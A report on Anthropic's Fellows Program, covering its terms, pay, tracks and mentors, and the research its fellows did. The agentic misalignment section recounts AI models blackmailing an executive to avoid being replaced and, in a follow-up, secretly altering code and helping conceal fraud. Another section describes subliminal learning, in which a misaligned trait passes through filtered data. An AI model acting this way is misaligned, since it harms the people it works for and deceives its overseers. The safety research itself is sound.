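# The Anthropic Fellows Program after its first cohort: larger intakes, rolling admission and new tracks, 2025–2026

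## The first cohort and the terms it set

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays researchers and engineers from outside Anthropic, an American AI company, to do full-time research for a few months, guided by its staff. It began as a pilot in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. The pilot had room for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in the program since early 2025.

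Anthropic makes Claude, a family of large language models: programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on their own. Its founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that mean to balance profit against a social purpose. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*, gave its valuation as $965 billion. (The Claude Corps of that title also has "fellows", but they coach nonprofits and have nothing to do with the research program.)

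A research fellowship funds someone to do research for a fixed term, usually with an experienced adviser, without offering a permanent job. When an AI company runs one, it also supplies the advisers, most of the research questions and the money for computing, and it gets several months to watch people work whom it may later want to hire. Anthropic did not guarantee anyone a job, but it wrote that a strong performance might show that a fellow would fit in at the company, and that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators.

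### Why Anthropic started it

The program launched in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. In the announcement, *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, Anthropic argued mainly from its own experience. Over the previous year it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and many of them, such as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had appeared at top venues. Anthropic concluded that it could speed up its safety work by supporting technically able people in their first attempts at safety research, whatever their previous experience.

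Anthropic's other reason was a shortage of people. It wrote that the field needed "a broader pool of researchers" and that many talented engineers wanted to move into it but did not know how. It gave no figures for the shortage, and a dozen projects that the company picked and supervised are weak evidence of how newcomers do in general. But the pilot risked little, since 10 to 15 fellows is roughly the scale at which Anthropic was already working with outsiders.

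### The pilot's terms

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, Anthropic set out the following terms.

| Term | Pilot, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Places | 10 to 15 |
| Length | 6 months, at 40 hours a week |
| Stipend | $2,100 a week, plus access to benefits |
| Research budget | about $10,000 per fellow per month |
| Models for research | publicly available APIs and open-source models |
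| Location | Berkeley or London; elsewhere case by case |
| Work authorization | US or UK, by the start of the program |
| Application deadline | January 20, 2025 |
| Start | mentor matching in March 2025, onboarding in mid-March |
| Employment | none by Anthropic |
| Intended output | a first-authored or co-first-authored paper from every fellow |

Over six months (26 weeks), the stipend comes to about $54,600 and the research budget to about $60,000 per fellow, so Anthropic planned to spend slightly more on each fellow's research than on their stipend. The two add up to between $1.1 million and $1.7 million for the whole cohort, excluding benefits and the mentors' time. Fellows shared the research money as a common pool, budgeted at a monthly rate per fellow. It covered compute (the processing power to run and train models), human data (payment to people who write or rate text for an experiment)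 and other research costs.

Under the pilot's terms, a fellow could test Claude through its API, the interface any customer can use to send requests to the model, or download an open model and examine its internals, but could not build a project on Anthropic's unreleased systems. This limits what a fellow can study, but it also gives outsiders a fair chance of repeating the work, as several groups did for one of the results below.

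Fellows in the San Francisco Bay Area or London could use shared workspaces that also hosted other safety researchers. They could regularly visit Anthropic's offices in San Francisco or London but would not have desks there. Supervisors would suggest project ideas, hold weekly research meetings and talk with fellows over Slack.

Anthropic aimed the program at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to switch into safety, though people at any career stage could apply. It looked for strong Python programming, a technical background and the ability to run a project independently. It considered earlier safety research useful but not necessary. Applicants also had to want to continue doing empirical safety research after the fellowship. People with coursework or other obligations could apply if they had 40 hours a week for research.

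A paper from every fellow was an ambitious target for six months, especially for people new to the field. Anthropic later said that over 80 percent of the first cohort produced papers. The announcement also foreshadowed the program's later move to rolling admission. Anthropic planned to assess applications and make offers as they came in, with January 20 as the last date, and wrote that any subsequent cohorts would "start on a rolling basis".

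### Mentors and research areas

Anthropic listed fourteen potential mentors: Joe Benton, Kyle Fish, Evan Hubinger, Akbir Khan, Jan Leike, Samuel Marks, Nina Panickssery, Andi Peng, Ethan Perez, Fabien Roger, John Schulman, Mrinank Sharma, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Alex Tamkin. That is about one mentor per fellow, a generous ratio if all of them took part. Perez now leads the company's Alignment Science team and Hubinger its Alignment Stress-Testing team, according to Anthropic's 2026 call for a related residency.

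The research areas need some explanation, because the later rounds keep most of them.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to keep models helpful and honest even when they are more capable than the people checking them. In one such method, debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than either chooses one.

Adversarial robustness means keeping a model safe in unfamiliar situations or when someone tries to make it misbehave, for instance with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic grouped this area with AI control, the study of how people can use a model safely even if it is working against them.

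Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that would make it a serious threat, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Anthropic named them in the announcement's first paragraph but left them out of its list of areas.

In work on model organisms, researchers deliberately produce a model with some form of misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its makers' intentions, to study how the misalignment arises. The name comes from biology, where researchers learn about disease from mice and flies. Anthropic's examples included *Sleeper Agents*, a paper on deceptive models whose behavior persisted through safety training.

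Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, in order to make safety measures more precise. Model welfare, which the 2024 announcement called AI welfare, is the study of whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that deserve moral concern, how to test for them, and how developers should respond.

### Subliminal learning

In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic credited the first cohort with two results that became widely known. One is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Anthropic named Alex Cloud and Minh Le as the fellows, and their mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, who was not among the fourteen.

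Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to favor a certain animal or tree, had it write only numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. The student then named the teacher's favorite over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favorite, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the paper's publication in *Nature*. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

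This matters because developers routinely train new models on the output of older ones, and a filter for objectionable content would find nothing to remove in a list of numbers. Later work has confirmed the effect but found it to be much less general. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on models that anyone can download, since OpenAI no longer offers the training service that Cloud and colleagues used. In the most striking case, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, against 0.06 percent for the comparison student. But Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and the French model Ministral showed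 almost no effect for any trait.

The training method seems to matter as much as the model. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rose and then fell as they made the addition larger, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. At one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent when tested without one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent. The paper's title goes slightly further than its evidence, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works and Nief and colleagues could not check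 whether the original GPT-4.1 result has the same cause.

*Nature*'s release had called the mechanism unclear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairly simple explanation. An instruction such as "you love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student that learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers acquires nearly the same shift. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Models of different kinds represent the same concept differently, which would explain why the trait does not transfer between them. Blank and colleagues also saw the trait transfer only with LoRA-style training.

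*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) showed that preferences can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text as well as through numbers, though the effect was strong for only two of the five traits tested. The original finding therefore still shows that traits can get past a content filter. How often this happens in commercial training is unknown, but the effect's dependence on LoRA suggests it may be rarer than the first results implied.

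### Agentic misalignment

The other result concerns AI agents, which are models with tools and some freedom to use them. Fellows and their colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how each model then found messages showing that the company was changing direction and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive responsible was hiding an affair. All 16 resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

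The experiment showed that safety training at several companies had failed to rule out blackmail, but these figures do not estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers had deliberately closed off the milder options and wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". When they removed the threats to the model and its goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

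Anthropic has since found a likely reason why its own models misbehaved in the blackmail scenario. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of a model using tools. The model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had absorbed about how AIs behave in such stories. In one test, the same model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

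To reduce the misbehavior, they first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, but the rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well, though it resembled the test far less.

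Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues interpret that score cautiously, with good reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, also scored close to zero on blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside study, reran two of the published scenarios and got mostly refusals from several companies' models. It used very few runs, and the scenarios had been public for about a year, so newer models may have learned to recognize them.

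*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose first author did the work as a fellow, reports that new scenarios still reveal failures. In simulated workplaces, newer models from several companies secretly altered code, helped a user conceal fraud and knowingly mislabeled data.

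## Longer lists of places, shorter terms and an AI security track: the rounds announced in 2025

Anthropic announced the second round on July 29, 2025, about four months after the first cohort began. It planned to take about 32 fellows, two to three times as many as in the pilot, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025), a summary of the company's post on X. Anthropic's UK job posting doesn't give the number, so this figure depends on the X post, and the number who took part may have been different.

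Blockchain.News, citing a later post, reported that applications were due by August 17 and that fellows would start between October 2025 and January 2026. The round again covered only AI safety. In December Anthropic opened another call, with much higher pay, a fixed four-month term and a separate AI security track.

### Two months, then perhaps four more

Anthropic wrote separate postings for the US, the UK and Canada for the summer call, and copies of them survive on job boards. In each, it offered about two months of work, with a possible four-month extension "based on how well the collaboration is going".

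Under the timetable in the UK copy, fellows would choose their projects in mid- to late October, Anthropic would decide on extensions in mid-December, and extended fellowships would end in mid- to late April. A fellow who started in October could still work for six months, as in the pilot, but Anthropic promised only the first two. Since choosing a project took up the first week, fellows had perhaps seven weeks to earn the four-month extension.

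The shorter term was a sensible way for Anthropic to take on more newcomers, because it could stop a project that was going badly without paying for another four months. The fellows carried the risk, since an engineer might have had to quit a job for two months of stipend. That came to about $18,000 in the US, where Anthropic kept the pilot's rate of $2,100 a week. Anthropic asked for people who could stay at least two months and ideally six, which suggests that it hoped to extend many of the fellowships.

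Seven weeks is also very little time to write a paper. Anthropic dropped the pilot's goal of a paper from every fellow and asked fellows to aim for a public output, such as a paper submission.

The research budget rose from about $10,000 per fellow per month in the pilot to about $15,000, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellowship Offers $2,100 Weekly Stipend and $15K Compute Budget* (2025). A US fellow who stayed for six months would cost Anthropic about $145,000 in stipend and research money. If all 32 fellows had done so, the total would have been about $4.6 million, compared with at most $1.7 million for the pilot.

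UK fellows would get £1,300 a week. An outside firm would employ the fellows. Anthropic called it its "third-party talent partner" and did not name it. The US benefits included medical, dental and vision insurance and a 401(k) retirement plan.

Fellows were therefore not Anthropic employees. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellowship Program Opens to External Applicants* (2025), though, the company planned to make full-time offers to some who finished, and it welcomed people with ties to other organizations, such as PhD students. Anthropic was more cautious in the UK posting, where it repeated that it guaranteed no one a job.

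### How Anthropic chose fellows

The UK copy also has the fullest account of the selection process. Applicants first submitted a form and named references who could describe working with them. They then took a 90-minute automated Python coding test, in which they wrote fairly simple code, reorganized it and adapted it to new requirements. Anthropic conceded that most such tests are "pretty bad", but it considered this one as informative as an interview for some of its teams. Meanwhile, it collected written feedback from the references.

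The next stage was a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. In the final stage, the candidate and a team lead from Alignment Science spent 15 minutes coming up with research ideas and ways to pursue them. The candidate also spent five hours on a research project at home and then discussed it in a 30-minute review. Anthropic called the candidate's references during this stage.

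An applicant who completed every step spent just over eight hours on tests and interviews. About 70 percent of that time went to the research discussion and the project, and the rest went to tests of ordinary programming. This suits a program that did not require experience in safety or machine learning, although a five-hour project is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job.

Anthropic interviewed applicants on a rolling basis until August 17, then only at set times, with a firm cut-off date for each stage. It aimed to make all offers by early October and gave people a week to answer, or longer if they asked.

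Anthropic matched fellows with mentors after making offers, so it picked people before it knew what they would work on. In a later description of the program, Anthropic said its researchers pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. The matching was to take several discussion sessions in October 2025, and even people who planned to start later had to set aside a few hours for them.

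In the December posting, Anthropic briefly described the selection process as an application with a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. It did not mention a take-home project.

### A fixed term and much higher pay

Anthropic opened applications for its next two cohorts on December 11, 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* (2025). The terms differed from those of the summer call as follows.

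| Term | Summer 2025 call | December 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Apply by | August 17, 2025 | January 12, 2026 |
| Start | October 2025 to January 2026 | May or July 2026 |
| Length | 2 months, possibly 4 more | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Weekly stipend, US | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Weekly stipend, UK | £1,300 | £2,310 |
| Research money per fellow | about $15,000 a month | about $15,000 a month for compute, plus other expenses |
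| Places | about 32 | not stated in the postings |

The weekly stipend rose by 83 percent in the US and 78 percent in the UK. Anthropic offered Canadian fellows C$4,300 a week. Over four months, or about 17 weeks, the stipend comes to about $65,000 in the US, £39,000 in the UK and C$73,000 in Canada. A US fellow would earn almost $11,000 more in four months than a pilot fellow had earned in six.

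The raise looks even larger if you count only the guaranteed months. An October fellow in the US was guaranteed two months and about $18,000, and a May fellow four months and about $65,000. Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its postings. But the new rate, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, makes it much easier for an experienced engineer to leave a job, and Anthropic had designed the pilot mainly for mid-career professionals.

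The compute budget comes to about $60,000 over four months, slightly less than Anthropic planned to spend on a US fellow's stipend. In the pilot, the research budget had been larger than the stipend.

In the summer, Anthropic kept the pilot's rule that fellows work with open-source models and public APIs. In December it also loosened the rule slightly, writing that they would "primarily" do so.

The deadline for both cohorts was originally January 12. But in March 2026 Anthropic had closed applications only for the May cohort and was still taking them for July and later, with the same pay and list of mentors.

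### Workspaces, visas and Constellation

Anthropic again provided shared workspaces in Berkeley and London, where mentors would visit the fellows. It was also open to remote fellows elsewhere in the US, the UK or Canada. In the summer call, Anthropic had allowed remote work within the UK but strongly preferred people who could be based in London.

Fellows had to be in one of the three countries during the program and have permission to work there full time. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its employees, but it said it could not do so for fellows, who had to get any missing work permission themselves. This ruled out anyone who needed an employer's sponsorship to work there.

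In the summer call, Anthropic said it could support fellows on F-1 student visas if they were eligible for full-time work under OPT or CPT, two schemes that let foreign students in the US take jobs in their field of study. It did not mention these schemes in December, though a student with such permission would seem to meet the general rule.

In December Anthropic named Constellation as its official recruiting partner. Constellation is a non-profit that runs a research center in Berkeley for people working on AI safety and security. It manages the program's applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace that hosts fellows. Its research programs team also supports the OpenAI Fellowship and Constellation's own program, Astra.

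The same organization helps to run both Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Astra pays $8,400 a month, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, and offers about the same compute budget as Anthropic's program. Anthropic's old US rate was close to Astra's, at roughly $9,100 a month, but its new rate of roughly $16,700 is about twice Astra's.

Astra is more accessible to foreigners, however. It supports fellows on J-1 exchange visitor visas and students on F-1 visas, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. A strong candidate with no right to work in the US might therefore get into Astra but not into the better-paid program that Constellation helps run for Anthropic. Astra's example also suggests that visa support is feasible for a research fellowship of a few months, at least in the US.

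### Who might mentor the fellows

Anthropic listed 15 potential mentors for safety research in each call, and 11 of them were on both lists: Joe Benton, Trenton Bricken, Collin Burns, Jan Leike, Samuel Marks, Nina Panickssery, Ethan Perez, Sara Price, Fabien Roger, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Alex Tamkin. In December Anthropic added Sam Bowman, Nicholas Carlini, Kyle Fish and Logan Graham. Fish had already been on the pilot's list. Emmanuel Ameisen, Evan Hubinger, Akbir Khan and Jack Lindsey no longer appeared.

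These changes may not mean much, because the people listed were only potential mentors, and in December Anthropic added that there were others. Someone on the list may never have taken a fellow, and someone missing from it may have done so. Ameisen and Lindsey, for example, had mentored one of the past projects advertised in the December posting, a set of open-source tools for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Both calls also listed the same five research areas, including interpretability.

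The pilot had about one listed mentor per fellow, while the summer call had about one for every two planned places. Anthropic still promised each fellow one-to-one mentoring, according to Blockchain.News, so some mentors would have to take more than one fellow or Anthropic would need mentors who were not on the list.

### The AI security track

The December call had two postings, one for safety and one for AI security. In the security posting, Anthropic wrote that AI had reached "an inflection point" in its effect on cybersecurity. The company said Claude could outperform human teams in some cybersecurity competitions and was helping Anthropic find flaws in its own code that attackers could exploit. Anthropic wanted fellows to speed up the use of AI to defend code and infrastructure.

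Anthropic gave no figures for these claims in the posting. It did have some evidence from its own fellows, who had already built AI agents that found exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. That study also shows why this kind of defensive work is delicate, since a thief could use the same agents to find flaws.

Anthropic named five potential mentors: Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr, Evyatar Ben Asher, Keane Lucas and Newton Cheng. Carlini, who was also on the safety list, had co-mentored the smart-contract study. Warr is the technical lead of Anthropic's infrastructure security engineering team, according to *Keri Warr*, a page from MATS, another AI safety fellowship program. The projects Warr offers there aim to protect AI systems themselves, for instance by preventing the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)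 or by using AI to detect insider threats. If Warr brought similar projects to the Anthropic program, the new track would cover more than defending ordinary software.

Anthropic looked mostly for experience in offensive security, such as penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. It also valued bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, and reported CVEs, which are entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Contributions to open-source software for security or language models counted too, as did a willingness to do the "dirty work" behind good results.

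None of this was required. As in the safety track, applicants only had to be fluent in Python and free to work full time for four months. The pay, compute budget, workspaces and visa rule were also the same, and Anthropic kept the line saying it sought people who wanted to move into full-time AI safety research. At this point security was a branch of the safety program, with its own mentors and a different ideal candidate.

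Anthropic told applicants to choose either the safety track or the security track, whichever best matched their interests and background. The choice cannot have been obvious for some people. Anthropic had added cybersecurity to the backgrounds it wanted for the safety track, and someone who studied jailbreaks could have fit either one. The safety track listed adversarial robustness, and Anthropic later included rapid defenses against new jailbreaks among its examples of fellows' security work.

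## Five tracks and rolling admission in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic added three tracks to the existing two, safety and security. Applicants no longer had to choose between tracks, because one form covered all five, and applications stayed open between cohorts. Two of the new tracks cover building and training AI models, and the third covers economics and policy. Some of the new projects involve making Claude more capable, which raises the question of how far this is still a safety program.

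In early March, Anthropic was accepting applications on a rolling basis for July 2026 and beyond, but only for safety and security. In April, it listed five tracks and wrote that it was expanding the program "across teams at Anthropic".

### Rolling admission in practice

Anthropic now reads applications as they arrive, and a cut-off date only determines which cohort an applicant can join.

| Cohort | Apply by | Start |
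|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | January 12 | May |
| July 2026 | April 26, later May 3 for economics and policy | July 20 |
| September 2026 | no date in the postings | late September |
| January 2027 | October 18 | January |

The May 3 date comes from an economics and policy posting that Anthropic (2026) published on May 1. Either that track got an extra week or Anthropic extended the deadline for everyone.

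Applicants who miss a deadline now face a much shorter delay. Those who missed the pilot's deadline in January 2025 had to wait six months for the next call, while those who missed the cut-off for July 2026 could still start in late September, about two months after the July cohort.

The gap between the application deadline and the start date also became shorter. People who applied by January 12, 2026 would start in May or July, four to six months later. The gap was 12 weeks for the July cohort and is about the same for January 2027. The shorter gap suits people who want to start soon but allows less time to leave a job or arrange a move.

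Anthropic now starts a new cohort before the last one has finished. A four-month fellowship that began on July 20 would end around November 20, roughly two months after the September cohort arrived. Mentors and workspaces therefore have to serve two groups at once for part of the year.

People who cannot start with a cohort may be able to start at another time. In April Anthropic offered this only in "exceptional circumstances", but by the September round it had softened this to "some circumstances" and told applicants to mention the problem on the form. People who cannot commit to all four months of the fellowship can also apply, and Anthropic considers each case individually.

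Applicants fill in a single form, and Anthropic considers each of them for every track by default because it expects the tracks to need similar skills. The form asks which tracks they prefer, partly because some tracks have their own assessment steps. The selection process is otherwise the same as in the December call. Anthropic does not say whether it would offer someone a place in a track they had not asked for, so an applicant who wants to do only safety research would be wise to say so.

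### ML Systems & Performance

Fellows in this track build the software that large-scale machine learning (ML) depends on. Anthropic named two potential mentors, Alwin Peng and Zygi Straznickas, and listed four example projects.

Two of the examples involve accelerators, the specialized chips that companies use to train and run large models. One fellow might build a simulator that runs accelerator workloads on an ordinary processor, presumably so that engineers can test code without using expensive chips. Another might extend an open-source project to support more kinds of accelerator.

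Another possible project is to build computing infrastructure for other fellows whose research needs a lot of computing power. This could directly help the safety track, where someone studying the inside of a large open model may need many chips working together, and a newcomer with four months can easily lose several weeks getting that to work. The last example is a pipeline that produces synthetic data (artificial training examples) or practice tasks for models.

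Anthropic looked for strong software engineers who had built complex ML systems and could combine research with reliable engineering. It valued experience (from trading, for example) with large distributed systems, in which many computers share one job. It also valued experience training or evaluating language models and finding out why a training run has gone wrong.

### Reinforcement Learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and making the model more likely to do what scored well. An RL environment consists of the task, the tools the model can use, and the scoring rule. For example, an environment for programming might give the model a faulty program to repair and award a point for each test the repaired program passes.

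Anthropic named seven potential mentors for the track: Ruhua Jiang, Kaidi Cao, Sunny Duan, David Brandfonbrener, Colt Steele, Dino Distefano and Will Williams. Fellows might build tools that use models to examine and improve training data, study how models generalize from their training, work on RL algorithms, or build environments for safety-related tasks.

The most controversial item on the list is creating environments to "improve Claude models at capabilities that are within your domain of expertise". A chemist, for example, could write chemistry problems whose answers a program can check, and Anthropic could then train Claude on them.

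For this track, Anthropic kept the rule that fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs. A fellow does not need access to Claude's weights to write a good environment, because the fellow can test it on the public version of Claude and leave the training to Anthropic.

A bigger problem is that the program aims for public outputs, but a company has good reason to keep its best training environments private, since competitors could train their own models on them. Fellows who build environments for Claude may therefore have less to publish than those who study generalization.

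Anthropic wanted almost the same background as for ML Systems & Performance, apart from the reference to trading. The same engineer could plausibly apply for either track, so the shared form makes sense for at least these two.

### Economics and policy

Anthropic renamed this track soon after it opened, from Economics & Societal Impacts in April to The Anthropic Institute Fellows (Economics & Policy) by May 1. The old name remained in the list of tracks, even in postings for the September cohort. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, used the new name when it advertised the January 2027 cohort to its students.

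Anthropic listed Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory as potential mentors for economics projects. It listed Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Marina Favaro and Jim Baker as potential mentors for policy, security and society.

The economics projects include measuring AI's economic effects with data from outside Anthropic and finding better ways to study its impact on jobs. On the policy side, Anthropic suggested several questions:

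- As models grow, does AI help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity and biology?
- How much better does a model perform with a custom harness, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work?
- Which market mechanisms could make society more resilient to threats from AI?
- Which measurements of AI research could give early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones?

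The last of these is a safety question by almost any definition, and the one about attackers and defenders overlaps with the security track. So this track is closer to the program's original purpose than its name suggests.

It also grew partly out of the earlier program. Anthropic's examples of past work were *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, whose authors include Andi Peng and John Schulman. Tamkin, Peng and Schulman were all listed as mentors for the pilot.

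Applicants did not need experience in economics or policy, but they had to be fluent in Python, which must rule out many policy researchers. Anthropic wanted people who could turn findings into recommendations and follow the team's priorities instead of their own research agenda. That last preference calls for some caution, because an AI company has a commercial interest in what economists conclude about AI and jobs. Anthropic also asked for people who write up their results well "even when they're null or unexpected", but whether fellows can publish results that are awkward for the company will matter more than either stated preference.

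### The mentors as a whole

The safety mentor list Anthropic posted in March 2026 still included nine of the pilot's fourteen potential mentors.

The three new tracks had 14 potential mentors between them, compared with 19 for safety and security. These counts are only a rough guide to how Anthropic divides the program, because the mentor lists date from different months and do not show how many fellows each mentor takes.

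### Capabilities work in a safety program

Anthropic founded the program for safety research. As late as March 2026, it described the program as a way "to accelerate AI safety research" and looked for people who wanted to move into that field full time and reduce catastrophic risks.

In April Anthropic rewrote these lines. It now described the program as "designed to foster AI research and engineering talent" and wanted fellows who hoped to move into "empirical AI research". It still expected them to care about making AI safe and beneficial, but it removed the mention of catastrophic risks from the general requirements and kept it only for the AI security track.

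Anthropic's stated reason for the expansion was the success of the safety program. That is a good reason to copy the format, since any research team might benefit from a few months of work by a promising outsider, but it does not explain why work on Claude's capabilities belongs in the same program as safety research.

The two goals can conflict. Anthropic started the program partly because too few people worked on AI safety, and a fellow who spends four months making Claude better at chemistry does little to change that. More capable models can also do more harm if safety measures fail, so this work may add to the problem other fellows are trying to solve.

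The new tracks have their own mentors and need not take places from safety research. Some of their projects, such as environments for safety tasks and infrastructure for other fellows, support that research. Anthropic could also have hired people to improve Claude without a fellowship, so the program may have little effect on how fast Claude's capabilities grow.

Anthropic has not published how many places each track gets. If it kept to its plans for the first two rounds, those rounds account for fewer than 50 of the more than 200 fellows. About 150 would then have started in May 2026 or later, and those who started from July onward could have been in any of the five tracks.

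Anthropic has at least begun to separate safety and security work from capabilities work. In April, Constellation, the Berkeley research center, was handling applications and hosting fellows regardless of track. In the postings for the September cohort, Anthropic wrote that Constellation supports fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic itself supports those on "capabilities-focused projects". It did not say which group economics and policy fellows belong to.

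Everyone still applied through Constellation's portal, but Anthropic said it was working on separate applications for future rounds. This would be an improvement for applicants, who could then apply for safety research without also being candidates for capabilities work. It would also end Constellation's awkward role, as a non-profit dedicated to AI safety and security, in recruiting people to make Claude more capable.

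Although the program now has five tracks, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog still calls it the "Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research" and describes only safety research, in which it includes AI security. USC Viterbi listed all five tracks for its students and referred them to that page for more information.

### Pay for January 2027

For the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic raised the stipend for economics and policy fellows and gave the track its own application form.

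| Weekly stipend | September 2026 cohort | January 2027, economics and policy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | $3,850 | $4,615 | 20% |
| Pounds | £2,310 | £3,440 | 49% |
| Canadian dollars | C$4,300 | C$6,470 | 50% |
| Euros | none | €4,110 | new |

The US stipend is now equivalent to $240,000 a year, or about $78,000 over four months, up from about $65,000. The increases in Britain and Canada are much larger, apparently because Anthropic stopped paying fellows there less than those in the US. The new British and Canadian stipends match the US one at exchange rates of about $1.34 to the pound and C$1.40 to the US dollar, close to recent market rates.

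The euro rate is odd, because Anthropic still requires fellows to live and have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada. It may be preparing to admit people elsewhere in Europe, but it has not said so. It still does not sponsor visas. The posting names a shared workspace in San Francisco instead of those in Berkeley and London, though fellows can also work remotely.

It is unclear whether the other four tracks will pay the same in January. The AI security and reinforcement learning postings for September both listed the old rates. Anthropic's program page for the January cohort lists the compute budget, still about $15,000 a month, but refers readers to the job posting for the stipend.

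### Other fellowships and the Residency

Anthropic also opened three separate schemes in 2026, two of which pay much more than the Fellows Program. The STEM Fellows program, which ran from June 15 to September 15 in San Francisco, offered scientists and engineers about $3,800 a week to test Claude in their own fields and help fix its weaknesses. This was slightly less than the Fellows Program paid at the time. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a similar scheme for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, and experts in policy and law. It pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months from January 12, 2027, or roughly $6,000 to $10,000 a week, so an economist could earn far more there than as an economics and policy fellow starting the same month. The Anthropic Residency is for people who have already led ambitious technical work, such as professors and company founders.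 Anthropic says it "builds on" the Fellows Program and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for placements of six weeks to six months. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) gives a UK range of £265,000 to £375,000 and lists ML systems, reinforcement learning, safety and security among the teams involved. All three schemes offer access to frontier models, and the STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellows can also use Anthropic's internal tools, whereas people in the Fellows Program mostly use public models and tools.

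## What fellows published and where they went

Nearly all of the fellows' best-known work is in AI safety and security. As of November 21, 2026, Anthropic credits no publication to the ML Systems & Performance or Reinforcement Learning tracks on its main program page. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the first fellows who could have joined those tracks started on July 20 and were only just finishing. The work Anthropic names includes Petri, a tool for auditing models automatically, and model spec midtraining, which teaches a model its developer's written guidelines partway through training.

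### AI agents and smart contracts

Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues studied smart contracts, the blockchain programs that handle money. Security researchers rarely know what a software flaw is worth, because that depends on who uses the software and how much a repair costs. Smart contracts make the value easier to estimate because their code is public and the currency they hold has a market price. Xiao and Killian were the fellows, and Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng mentored them. The study came out on December 1, 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *AI Agents Uncover $4.6M in Blockchain Smart Contract Exploits* (2025).

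The researchers collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each, they gave an AI agent an hour to find the flaw and take money in a simulated copy of the blockchain. An attempt succeeded if the agent gained at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The researchers converted the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

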